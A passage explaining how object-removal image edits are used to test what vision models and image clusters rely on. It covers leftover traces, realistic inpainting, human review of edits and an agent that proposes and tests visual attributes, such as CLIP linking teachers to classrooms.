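In the COCO experiment, a detector still found the erased object in 20 of the 100 edited photographs, probably because of shadows or other traces left behind. In a cluster test, such traces would make an erased person seem less important to the grouping than they are, because their shadow might keep the photograph in its cluster. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) excludes these cases, for example when a car is gone but the red glare of its taillights is still visible.

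Editing can also add something to a photograph, such as a smudge where the person stood. The smudge might move the photograph to a cluster of blurry pictures, which would make the person seem *more* important. *What Do They See?* (2026) fills the gaps with realistic background instead of blacking them out or blurring them, and argues that any change in the model's output is then a response to the missing object. Realistic filling helps, but the 20 photographs with traces show that this claim needs checking.

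Wen and colleagues had two people look at every edited image, and the researchers reviewed each one that either person had flagged. They repeated all the removals with an older type of image generator, and the main differences between people and models remained. They also measured changes outside the erased area, since removing a television had also removed its pink glow from the wall. Removing a larger object changed the rest of the picture slightly more, but the correlation between an object's size and how well the rest of the picture was preserved was weak (−0.17). The glow should go if the researcher wants to know what the room would look like without the television, but not if the aim is to change only the television.

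A removal test also needs a property to remove, and the vocabulary may not contain the right one. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to propose a property, create or edit images with and without it, and revise the proposal if the scores don't change as expected. The paper reports that CLIP recognises teachers partly by their classrooms, and that the detector YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to find pedestrians. The method works with any model that gives an image a score, so the score could be the image's closeness to a cluster's centre.

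Li and colleagues also built artificial models that relied on two known properties. The agent found both properties in four of the five models that required them together, but in only one of the five where either was enough, probably because it stopped after finding the first. Either of two properties could easily be enough to place an image in a cluster, too. In the example of 200 photographs, the 70 that never moved may be in the cluster because of the indoor light, and the researcher would have to edit those separately to find out.
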